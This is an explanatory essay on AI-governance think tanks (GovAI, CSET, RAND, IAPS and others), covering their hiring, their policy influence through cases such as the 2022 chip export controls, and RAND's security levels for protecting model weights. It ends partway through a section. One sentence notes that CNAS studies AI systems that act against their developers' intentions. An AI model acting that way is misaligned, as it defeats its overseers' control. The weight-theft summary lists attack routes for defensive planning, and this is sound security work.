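# Think tanks as a route into AI governance: the staff they need and how they recruit them

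## What think tanks are and which ones work on advanced AI

A think tank is an organisation outside government that researches policy questions to inform or influence decisions. A small group of think tanks, mainly in Washington and London, works on advanced artificial intelligence: what the newest systems can do, what harm they might cause, who should have the chips that run them, and what rules governments and companies should adopt. This subject is called AI governance, a term that covers both the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. These think tanks also take on and train newcomers to the field, many of whom later work in government or at AI companies.

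The sociologist Thomas Medvetz, in *Hybrid Intellectuals*, ties the present meaning of "think tank" to the birth of government contract institutes such as the RAND Corporation, which dates from 1946. The Brookings Institution, now a textbook example of a think tank, was already thirty years old by then. Scholars have never agreed on a definition, as the political scientist James McGann (2016) found when he reviewed their attempts in *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States*. The broadest definition, any institution that supplies policy research and advice, includes interest groups and government agencies. Requiring independence would exclude many European think tanks, because those in Germany and the Netherlands often have close ties to political parties.

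### Neighbouring institutions

Think tanks most resemble university departments, but the two differ in purpose. Think tank researchers study a question because they want a policy to change, so they write for officials and newspaper readers as well as other scholars. University affiliation doesn't distinguish the two, since by McGann's estimate more than half of all think tanks belong to universities.

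Advocacy groups are harder to separate from think tanks. McGann's test is whether research informs the effort to persuade. The think tank entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), treats research and advocacy as two ends of a continuum. The continuum fits the AI cases better. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported on the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which launched in August 2023 and published research and polling. By October its staff had met two dozen lawmakers and were planning to move into formal lobbying, which makes the group hard to classify as either a think tank or an advocacy group.

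Government bodies do similar analysis with the authority of the state. McGann counts the US Congressional Research Service as a think tank, but a definition that requires an organisation to be outside government excludes it. That definition also excludes the UK AI Security Institute, a government team that studies AI capabilities and risks, and the EU AI Office, which helps carry out the EU's AI Act. Policy teams at AI companies may study the same questions as a think tank, but they work for a firm with a product to sell. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says in *AI policy and strategy research* that such teams may have real influence on how their employers handle risk, but warns that the work may also help to advance the technology.

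### Frontier AI, compute and export controls

Most of the AI think tanks concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The models that qualify change as more capable ones are released. IAPS, a think tank described below, named Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in its review of 2025 as the releases that closed the year, and newer models have since overtaken them.

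Companies train and run these models on computing power, or compute, which comes chiefly from specialised chips in data centres. Compute attracts policy researchers because it is physical. A government can count chips, see where they go and sometimes stop them, which is harder to do with an algorithm that someone can email abroad. Researchers are therefore interested in export controls, which forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad or require a licence to do so. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers at one Washington think tank were already studying such controls for AI hardware in 2019, when few policymakers gave the technology much thought. Some chips get past these controls. IAPS lists among its 2025 work a catalogue of evidence that substantial quantities of AI chips were being smuggled into China.

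### The main organisations

The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, is among the oldest. It began at Yale University in 2016, became an academic centre at Oxford in 2018, and left in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. It has offices in Washington and London. Most of its work concerns what general-purpose AI means for security and the economy. GovAI's *Team* page listed 60 people in November 2026. Of these, 27 held research posts, five were research managers, who supervise research projects and staff, and most of the others worked in operations, hiring or administration. The permanent Washington office is recent, and GovAI (2026) hopes to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens.

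The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in early 2019 at Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service in Washington and is still part of the university. Its purpose is to give policymakers data-driven analysis of new technologies and their consequences for security. It had more than 50 full-time staff in July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* entry.

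RAND studies nearly every area of public policy. On 1 October 2025 it merged its Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) with the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats, to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). Sella Nevo, then its director, said in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) that CAST's key role was to bring the technology, national security and policy communities together. CAST's leadership page, RAND's *Staff*, lists separate heads for AI policy, AI security and biological risk. The centre's listed research areas include compute, AI's power needs, the security of frontier systems, and the development of AI analysts that would do CAST's own research "at machine speed and scale". Such analysts may in time change what the centre wants from human recruits.

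The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is younger and began publishing in September 2023, by Matsakis's account. It operates under the legal and administrative umbrella of another think tank, Rethink Priorities, and answers to that organisation's board. Staff work remotely, though IAPS prefers recruits in Washington. *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* listed three teams at the launch, one each on AI regulation, compute, and international governance and China. IAPS has since added a team on AI in national security, and it added ten staff in 2025.

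The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank founded in 2007, started with defence and foreign policy and later added AI. Its AI work covers cyber and biological weapons, AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, and the governance of compute.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) does legal research. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* traces its origins to a group that met at Harvard Law School in 2019 and started the Legal Priorities Project, which looked at pandemics and institutional design before the founders turned to AI. LawAI has hubs in Washington and in Cambridge, England, and its core team grew from 20 to 28 people during 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

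In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises government on extreme risks in two areas, AI and biosecurity, according to the EA Forum's entry *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. Its co-founder Angus Mercer came from the civil service, where he was head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, according to *Angus Mercer*, a profile by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk.

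The EU has fewer well-known organisations of this kind. SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris, works on how companies manage the risks of their models. The Future Society, which also recruits in Washington, has a European AI governance team. One fellow listed in IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* spent his placement there working on ways to prevent serious AI incidents, drawing on other industries' experience.

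The field is small, and some people hold roles at more than one organisation. According to GovAI's staff page, CSET's interim executive director, Helen Toner, sits on GovAI's board. GovAI's affiliates and adjunct fellows include LawAI's director of research, SaferAI's head of research, two people from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and several who hold posts at RAND. If a newcomer impresses one of these employers, others have probably heard of them too.

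### Weaver's three types

R. Kent Weaver of the Brookings Institution proposed the best-known way of sorting think tanks in *The Changing World of Think Tanks* (1989), which divides them into "universities without students", contract researchers and advocacy tanks. McGann, who later worked with him on the scheme, describes the types by their staff, funding, agenda and products.

| | University without students | Contract researcher | Advocacy tank |
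|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Strong academic credentials | Strong academic credentials | Political or ideological credentials |
| Main funders | Foundations, companies, individuals | Government agencies | Foundations, companies, individuals |
| Who sets the agenda | Researchers and foundations | The agency that pays | The organisation's leaders |
| Usual product | Books and journal articles | Reports for the client | Short papers on current issues |

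Weaver thought that each model had inherent tensions and that mixing models could be difficult. Contract researchers can face pressure from their clients. McGann recounts that the US Agency for International Development sponsored a 1995 study of its own programmes in South Africa. The researchers concluded that the programmes deferred too often to the ruling party, and the agency refused to release the study until that conclusion was removed. Universities without students have a milder problem, because scholars like to qualify their findings while policymakers want them short.

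CSET and GovAI are closest to the first type. CSET has long-term philanthropic funding, and GovAI's researchers publish in *Science* and at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, although they also prepare private analysis for governments and companies. RAND is McGann's standard example of a contract researcher, but that label doesn't fit its centre CAST well, because RAND describes much of CAST's research as "independently initiated and supported by donors". CAST's funding and agenda therefore resemble those of a university without students. LawAI publishes scholarly articles and consults for governments and industry.

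Pure advocacy think tanks are rarer in this group. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research institute that takes no corporate money and aims to hold the technology industry to account, is close to one. Its staff look for moments when a policy could pass and work with a coalition of allies to take advantage of them. Whether IAPS fits the description is more debatable. It calls itself nonpartisan, and its researchers do long studies as well as quick briefings. But it began with the stated mission of reducing the risks of advanced AI, and Matsakis placed it in a "broad ideological tradition" whose chief worry is that AI might displace humans as the most powerful entities on the planet. Such a mission influences which questions researchers choose to study, even though it doesn't dictate their findings, and the same could be said of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

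Sources also disagree on which organizations count as think tanks. 80,000 Hours lists CSET, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience as think tanks, but puts GovAI, IAPS and LawAI under "research nonprofits", alongside a group that campaigns for state laws and a philanthropic funder. GovAI and IAPS both call themselves think tanks. LawAI has called itself an "independent legal research organization" in its annual report and an "independent think tank" on its home page. The label is a poor guide for someone looking for work. It is more useful to know who funds an organization, who chooses its research questions and who reads the results, because these determine what its researchers do all day.

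### The jobs on offer in July 2025

*Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy*, by Peter Wildeford, lists openings in July 2025 at think tanks, government bodies and advocacy groups. Wildeford co-founded IAPS, put its vacancies first, and chose the others from employers he admired. His list therefore gives a fair idea of the kinds of job available that month, but not how many there were of each kind. All of the openings have since closed.

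RAND's TASP, the forerunner of CAST, was looking for machine learning engineers, semiconductor experts, policy specialists and generalists. The engineers would serve as technical analysts, who apply knowledge of machine learning, computer security or data to policy questions. The semiconductor experts would know how companies design, make, sell and use AI chips. Generalists have good judgement, write clearly and learn new topics fast. According to Wildeford, TASP wanted people who could handle both rapid briefings and longer strategic projects.

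Other employers divided the work differently. IAPS advertised for researchers on security and on compute at $81,000 to $220,000 a year, and some of these jobs were open to people with as little as one year's experience. It also advertised for senior managers to lead teams of three to six. CNAS had openings from research assistant to senior fellow, all on three-year appointments, and one of the assistants would specialise in compute and semiconductors. Both also had openings outside research. CNAS wanted a coordinator to run the logistics of the whole project, and IAPS wanted someone to help run its fellowship.

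The think tanks differed from government more in pay and nationality rules than in the work itself. GovAI had offered research scholars £75,000 to £95,000 for a year and did not limit applications to British people. The UK AI Security Institute was offering a policy analyst £44,195 to £48,620 plus a pension, and accepted only UK nationals. RAND, IAPS and CNAS would consider non-Americans, while the EU AI Office required EU citizenship.

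In September 2026, IAPS was still looking for "strong frontier-AI-governance generalists". In its advertisement *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher*, it told applicants that they did not need a background in national security, even though the team works on national security.

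## How think tanks influence AI policy

Think tanks cannot pass laws, spend public money or refuse export licences. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, decides on export licences, so a researcher who wants fewer AI chips to reach China has to persuade somebody who can direct that bureau. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* describes three routes. Researchers can advise officials, become officials, or argue in public until politicians can safely back a proposal that once looked eccentric. The main test case in AI is the American chip controls of October 2022, which came after CSET had published on chips for almost three years and several of its staff had left for the White House.

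### Advice to officials

A government official usually covers more subjects than anyone could study properly, and a think tank employs people with time to study them. These people spend months on research, but they also need to know which office has the legal authority to act, what its staff are deciding this month and who there will talk to them. They may publish their findings in a report, but often they present them in a private briefing, a short memo or testimony to a committee. According to 80,000 Hours, the most effective think tanks first win the trust of officials and their staff, so that findings reach the right people when they can use them.

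*Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020), a short CSET paper, is a good example of advice that officials can use. An official could read it in half an hour and know which item to pursue. The Department of Commerce had opened a review of controls on emerging technologies in November 2018, so officials were already considering the question. Flynn assessed whether controls could work on software, algorithms, datasets, chips and the machines that make chips. General-purpose AI software was a poor target because companies were giving it away online and wanted it to spread. Chipmaking machines were a good target because firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold about 94% of them, and one essential type was made by a single company, which built a few dozen a year at $116 million each.

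Most think tank advice still has no effect on policy. Think tanks don't make the decisions, and officials who receive a sound recommendation have to weigh it against trade, diplomacy and complaints from companies that would lose sales. Sometimes a government adopts a measure but drops the conditions the think tank attached, as seems to have happened with CSET's advice on chips.

### Staff who move into government

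A think tank researcher who takes a government post may draft rules directly instead of having to persuade the people who do. American presidents fill roughly 4,000 political posts, including about 225 in the Executive Office of the President. 80,000 Hours notes that new administrations often recruit from think tanks that share their outlook. Junior researchers sometimes follow a senior colleague into government. These recruits bring subject knowledge, a reputation and contacts from their think tank work, and can start without a year of reading.

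From the beginning, one of CSET's stated goals was to prepare staff, students and affiliates for key roles in the policy community. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why that foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, committed $55 million over five years to CSET in January 2019. The foundation wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Jason Matheny, the founding director, left. Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, but the foundation recommended another $38.9 million that August.

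A researcher who joins the government may not be free to do what they proposed at the think tank. White House staff must advance the administration's policies whatever they have published before, and political appointments end with the president's term if not sooner. Someone trusted by one party may also be shut out by the other. Such moves can draw objections on principle as well. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* recounts that in 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies about their use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets them borrow staff from outside organisations. He argued that AI fellows who entered government this way might be shaping policy for the benefit of their organisations' funders. The charge is difficult to prove or answer because motives are hard to establish from outside, but it makes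 the network around a think tank a political target once power changes hands.

### Public argument

The third route is slower. Researchers may spend years writing articles, giving interviews and publishing reports that journalists can quote, in the hope of changing which proposals officials regard as respectable. Even a proposal that fails can make a later one easier to pass. 80,000 Hours thinks persistent advocacy matters most for policies whose benefits are spread thinly over many people, presumably because no single company or interest group gains enough to lobby for them.

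Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes such a change. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, senior members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Some in Washington came to believe that it was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Together with the existing rivalry with China, these beliefs supported a strategy of slowing Chinese progress by restricting chips. But ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, almost eight weeks after the chip rule, so the excitement that followed may help explain why the administration kept tightening its controls but not why it introduced them.

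Think tanks can't control how others use their arguments, and an argument that AI is dangerous can easily become an argument for getting it first. When Open Philanthropy made its case for funding CSET, it agreed with a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority and too little to accidents and arms races. Several years later, staying ahead of China had become one of the most common reasons in Washington for taking advanced AI seriously.

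### Why expertise has to come before the window

All of these routes depend on timing. A policy window is a short period in which an issue has attention and a proposal can pass. The political scientist John Kingdon popularized the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In his account, the problems people notice, the proposals specialists work on and the political mood develop largely independently. A window opens when all three come together and closes when attention moves on. Specialists therefore tend to prepare a solution in advance and wait for a problem to attach it to.

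Laws can follow events very quickly. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*. Nobody can start and finish a serious study of a supply chain in six weeks, let alone earn the trust of the officials who might use it. Officials in a hurry turn to people they already know, and 80,000 Hours gives the example of biosecurity specialists who were suddenly in demand as advisers when COVID-19 arrived. Preparation matters even more on technical subjects because there will often be few experts in the room, according to 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won’t matter*.

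Nobody knows in advance which issues will reach the policy agenda. 80,000 Hours advises newcomers to build expertise early, but also to stay flexible and avoid narrow goals, and these two pieces of advice are in tension. CSET's chip researchers were useful in 2021 because they had spent the previous two years on a quite narrow subject. Others who spent those years on a subject that never reached the agenda may have worked just as well without influencing policy.

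### CSET and the chip controls

CSET had a position on chips by December 2019, before the end of its first year. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) identified photolithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, as a key constraint on China's ability to make advanced chips. Only companies in the Netherlands and Japan sold the essential ones. Flynn's paper followed in February 2020. In April, Khan and Flynn (2020) wrote *Maintaining China’s Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* for the Brookings Institution. They argued that China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced chip factories if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands withheld their equipment.

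Two longer reports came out in January 2021, the month Joe Biden took office. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, 2021) examined each stage of the chain, looking for the points where the United States and its allies had most leverage. Its companion, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), turned those findings into a set of options with a decision tree. Khan wanted allied governments to refuse licences for the most advanced machines by default. He also wanted them to keep allowing most sales of finished chips to China for peaceful commercial use, because those governments would have leverage over China as long as it kept buying foreign chips.

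The moves into government began that same month. CSET reported that Biden had named its senior fellow Tarun Chhabra senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) dates the announcement of Matheny's appointment to 8 March. According to CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles*, he received three posts at once: deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, coordinator for the same subjects at the National Security Council, and deputy director for national security at the White House science office.

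Saif Khan, who wrote or co-wrote most of the chip papers, joined the National Security Council in April 2021. He was a director there, focusing on semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, according to his biography at the Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank where he now works (IFP, *Saif Khan*). He later became the principal adviser on AI policy to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department issues the chip rules. Ben Buchanan, another CSET fellow, was also a director at the National Security Council before becoming the White House special adviser for AI (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024).

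On 7 October 2022 the administration announced new controls that barred American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. The controls also covered chipmaking equipment and supercomputers. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by CSIS, another Washington think tank, called them a landmark in US-China relations. The administration had reportedly pressed other countries to adopt similar measures, and according to the American Institute of Physics, it went ahead without public commitments from them.

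| | CSET papers, 2020–2021 | Rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Control it first, together with allies | Controlled at the same time as chips |
| Advanced AI chips | Allow most commercial sales; restrict military, surveillance and similar uses | High-end AI chips barred from sale to China |
| Allies | Avoid acting alone where other suppliers exist | Went ahead without allies' public commitments |

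The rule matches the papers on equipment but differs from them on the other two points, significantly so on chips. In 2020 Flynn called AI chips "not yet a promising target", citing an American ban on selling Intel processors for a Chinese supercomputer. China used its own processors instead, the machine became the fastest in the world, and China's chip industry gained income and experience that Intel lost. Flynn thought broader controls on AI chips would have the same effect unless tighter controls on equipment came first.

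### Whether the rule needed CSET

The publications, the appointments, the contents of the rule and the overlap between what Khan studied at CSET and what he handled at the White House are all on record. It is reasonable to infer from that overlap that he or his former colleagues designed the rule, but there is little public evidence of who proposed which provision or whose arguments settled a disagreement. Matheny's part is especially uncertain. RAND (2022) announced in June 2022 that he would become its president on 5 July, so he had left government three months before the rule came out, although much of the preparation may have taken place while he was there.

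The mismatch between the papers and the rule is only weak evidence against CSET's influence. Khan had never ruled out controls on chips. His 2021 report listed several ways to impose them, along with possible limits on access to cloud computing, and he favoured targeted restrictions on Chinese military and supercomputing bodies. He may well have changed his mind after seeing intelligence he could not have seen at Georgetown, or his superiors may have overruled him. Either way, he was useful to have on staff because he had spent two years working out how each option would operate.

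There is a good deal of evidence that a rule like this would have come anyway. The first Trump administration had already blacklisted Huawei, and China hawks in that administration saw American dominance of chip design software and other chipmaking tools as a lever, according to an analysis hosted by American Moment. CSET was also not the only think tank with the idea, since CNAS recommended deeper controls on equipment in concert with allies. Most importantly, the policy had a powerful sponsor in Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) credits him with a leading role in an approach that aimed to keep the United States several generations ahead in semiconductors and AI. He did not need a think tank to persuade him of that goal. And Chhabra had worked at the National Security Council under President Obama, long before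 CSET existed, so he would probably have returned in 2021 wherever he was working.

CSET more likely affected the quality and speed of the measure than whether it happened. In *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Slesinger tried to reconstruct the episode. He guessed that a small White House team had driven the work, with senior protection and outside experts recruited for the purpose, but said he had no inside knowledge. Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter, contrasted the erratic measures of late 2020 with a rule he called "technologically literate, legal, and big enough to matter". CSET had been providing technical literacy since 2019, and Washington had few other sources of it on this subject. Controls of some kind were probably coming anyway, but without CSET they might have come later or been cruder. CSET's admirers sometimes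 claim more for it, but this would still be a considerable contribution from an organisation less than four years old.

Governments also influence think tanks, and use them to test and defend decisions they have already taken. Three weeks after the rule, the Commerce official responsible for export controls explained it at the think tank CNAS, in *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). When a think tank and a ministry take the same position, an outsider therefore cannot assume that the think tank took it first.

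### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

Dean Ball, a sceptic of regulation, took the staff route under the next administration. He had been a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University, and wrote a newsletter on AI policy. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. He joined the White House in April 2025 and became the lead writer of President Trump's AI Action Plan. He then moved to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right (80,000 Hours, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, 2025).

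Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within twenty years and regards AI-assisted work on bioweapons as a real threat. But he argues that nobody yet understands the shape or economics of the technology, and that laws written too early could lock in the wrong tools, such as rules for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, when it would be better to regulate companies. After new "reasoning" models impressed him, he publicly changed course and supported SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes.

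Ball's case supports the argument about windows. Trump ordered the plan in January 2025 with a deadline of 180 days, and about half of that time had passed when Ball arrived. A writer in that position has little time for study and has to arrive with his views already formed, especially since Ball has said that White House work can go from heavy to overwhelming without notice. His case also suggests that this route does not reliably favour a particular outlook, because administrations choose people whose views suit them. In 2025 that meant a critic of early regulation. Ball's influence on the plan is as hard to establish as Khan's on the chip rule, since the plan had to express the president's policy and other officials had a say in it.

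### The H200 sales of 2026

Expert opposition failed in the dispute over selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Khan had left government by late 2025, and his IFP page lists two studies of the likely effects of selling advanced chips to China, one from October on the B30A chip and one from 7 December on the H200 and its older relative, the H100. Policymakers therefore had detailed analysis from a former official who knew the subject well. CSET researcher Sam Bresnick argued in an article that relaxing the controls would undermine America's long-term advantage. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, warned Congress that H200 sales would speed up China's military modernisation.

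The administration allowed the sales anyway, in return for 25% of the proceeds. According to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, from Tech Policy Press, Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200 chips for 2026, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year.

Nvidia had been on the losing side in 2022, when the controls caught it off guard. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes how Nvidia's lobbyists then struggled in Washington until Huang bypassed the bureaucracy and began to strike deals with the president in person. Think tanks mostly reach a president through staff, using memos, meetings between departments and former colleagues who have become officials. Both their advice and their former colleagues in government therefore have much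 less influence when a president settles a matter directly with a chief executive.

### Measuring influence

Political scientists have studied the influence of think tanks for decades and have found it hard to measure. Donald Abelson, who compared American and Canadian institutes in *Do Think Tanks Matter?* (2002), warned against confusing visibility with influence. Think tanks can easily count press citations and committee appearances, and have every reason to, but these show only that somebody had a chance to hear an argument. In its guide, 80,000 Hours relies largely on this kind of evidence for CSET's success. CSET researchers testified to Congress about controls on hardware, journalists cited their reports, and Matheny ended up advising the president. 80,000 Hours also concedes that after a government enacts a policy, it is usually hard to know whether a given piece of research made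 a difference, or even whether the policy did good or harm.

Andrew Rich was more pessimistic in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004). The number of American think tanks had more than quadrupled since the 1970s, but their influence had not grown in proportion, partly because the newer ones were so openly ideological that officials came to distrust experts in general. He also found that research does most to shape a policy's content early on, before politicians have committed themselves, and that later they use it mainly to argue for positions they already hold. The two chip cases fit this pattern fairly well. CSET published its main proposals 21 months before the 2022 rule, while the studies of late 2025 appeared after the sides had already formed.

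In *Think Tanks in America* (2012), Thomas Medvetz describes think tanks as occupying a space between universities, politics, business and the media, and depending on all of them for money, standing and attention. If he is right, it makes little sense to treat a think tank as a separate body that influences government from outside. CSET fits his description closely. Before founding it, Matheny had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and the founding team listed by Open Philanthropy included people who had worked at the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. When such people "moved into government" in 2021, several were returning to it, and some of the ideas they took with them had presumably originated there.

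Most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time" if judged by whether they get policies implemented, according to Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. 80,000 Hours quotes him to support its view that think tanks' impact is "lumpy", sometimes very high but sporadic and hard to predict.

Think tank work can be worth doing even if most projects fail to change policy. Open Philanthropy described its grant to CSET as a "hits-based" bet, meaning that a funder can accept many failures if the occasional success is large enough to make up for them. If one project in twenty changes a policy, that change has to be worth more than the cost of all twenty. A rule that decides which countries can buy the most advanced AI chips could plausibly be worth many times that amount.

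The reply requires that somebody can recognise a hit and that the hit does good. Neither is settled for the chip controls. If Flynn's 2020 warning was right, the restrictions have helped build up the Chinese chip industry they were meant to hold back. A year after the rule, Schneider complained instead that loopholes had let Chinese firms make strategically significant advances in manufacturing. A funder who bets on rare, large successes also risks rare, large mistakes, and Open Philanthropy's own list of risks in 2019 included the possibility that CSET would draw officials into regulating AI too early.

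## What technical analysts do

Officials could use CSET's chip papers because somebody at CSET had worked out which machines mattered and who made them. Technical analysts do the same kind of work on the rest of AI. They judge what tests of a model show, advise on how to keep thieves from copying it, measure how fast AI is advancing, and check whether anyone could enforce a proposed rule. The job title can mislead applicants, because people in some of these posts spend more time writing and talking about technical subjects than building anything, as 80,000 Hours warns in its career guide *Technical governance*.

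### Judging what an evaluation shows

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Officials often see the result as a single figure, such as the share of hacking exercises the model completed. That figure depends heavily on how the testers set up the test, so a low score may mean only that the test was weak. A model that fails when it has to answer in one go may succeed once it can run programs, read the error messages and try again. Sella Nevo, CAST's director, told RAND in July 2026 that using AI agents in evaluations, so that the model could act over many steps, had revealed many capabilities that earlier tests missed.

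The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for AI companies to comply with the AI Act, gives a good idea of what an analyst needs to see. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code tell the EU AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how they drew out the model's full ability and, where possible, how its scores compare with human scores. They also provide at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. An analyst can use these samples to tell whether a model could not do a task or misunderstood the instructions, which the score alone would not show.

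Even a well-run test doesn't settle how dangerous a model is. A model that can't carry out a cyberattack alone may still greatly help a beginner, so evaluators measure both its independent performance and its "uplift", or how much it improves a person's work. Nevo summarised RAND's biological evaluations by saying that models are "getting closer" to making pathogens without human help. Officials must decide what level of capability is unacceptable, but they can hardly do so without someone to tell them what the tests left out.

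### Measuring trends and checking rules

Much of the measuring consists of deciding what to count. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience looked at more than 1,100 AI tools for biology from 76 countries and chose 57 at the frontier for closer study. They rated each on its capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and maturity. They marked thirteen "red", meaning a high priority for action, and many of the riskiest were fully open source. Other RAND researchers estimated that reforms to the American electricity grid could free between 92 and 297 gigawatts for uses such as AI by 2030. An official planning for data centres would need to know the width of that range as much as its midpoint.

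Governments often have nobody free to do this. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU safety chapter complained that AI Office staff constantly had urgent deadlines, so it was nobody's job to follow the frontier of AI and think about what it meant for the Office. They wanted the European Commission to set up a foresight unit to do this.

The same experts found a problem with one of the Act's central rules, which presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. Only a handful of models qualified when the law passed. The drafters had written their chapter for some 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. The rule would then be harder to enforce, because an office that can examine a dozen models closely can't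 do the same for hundreds. The drafters suggested raising the threshold, adding tests of capability, or letting companies quickly contest the presumption.

An analyst checking a rule of this kind has to consider how the regulated companies will respond, as well as what the technology will do. Soon after the United States introduced chip controls in 2022, Nvidia was selling a chip in China that fell just under the performance limit, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of the work is closer to institutional history than to engineering. For example, to find out what might work for AI companies, RAND researchers studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards.

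### From a question to advice: protecting model weights

An official who asks whether an AI company could stop a foreign government from stealing its best model will probably be told that the company takes security very seriously. The official can't check this, and two companies that give the same answer may mean quite different things by it. RAND (2024) tried to make the question answerable in *Securing AI Model Weights*, of which Nevo was the first-named author. No agency commissioned the study, which RAND funded with gifts from its supporters. One of the study's stated aims was to help policymakers discuss security with AI companies.

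The researchers first narrowed the subject to weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which encode its capabilities. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief with the weights could avoid that expense and run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), with no restrictions or monitoring. Weights are also easier to guard than other secrets. They fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's design.

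The team then interviewed 32 people (the report's conclusion gives 31). Six were government security specialists, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, and the others included security experts from industry and specialists in insider threats. The researchers used these interviews and a review of published sources to work through four steps.

1. They sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, from amateurs to the most capable states working on a top priority.
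2. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. A method could go on the list if they found evidence that somebody had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that were not public.
3. They scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each category of attacker. Experts commented on draft scores and later argued over them in workshops. The final scores are rough averages, though the researchers threw out opinions that known cases contradicted.
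4. They defined five security levels, one for each category of attacker, and assigned protective measures to them. A defence against a particular method belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use that method, meaning that they scored above 1.

Eight of the methods scored 1 for the three weaker categories of attacker but higher for at least one of the two strongest. Companies that think only about criminals could easily overlook these methods. Other methods were cheaper than many security experts realised. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device cost $180.

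| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, compulsory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A restricted software interface to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
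| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also thought a company could not be secure unless it limited access to the weights to the low tens of employees, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND published these disagreements alongside its recommendations, so an official could see that the advice on ordinary precautions was solid and that the advice on foreign intelligence services rested on contested judgement. Many of the experts judging the difficulty worked for the companies that would have to pay for the protection, which is hard to avoid when few others know how those companies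 work.

The finished advice named a set of levels and listed the measures for each. RAND did not decide which models needed which level, but the official could now ask the company which level it had reached, which it was aiming for and why that level was enough.

### How companies and governments have used the levels

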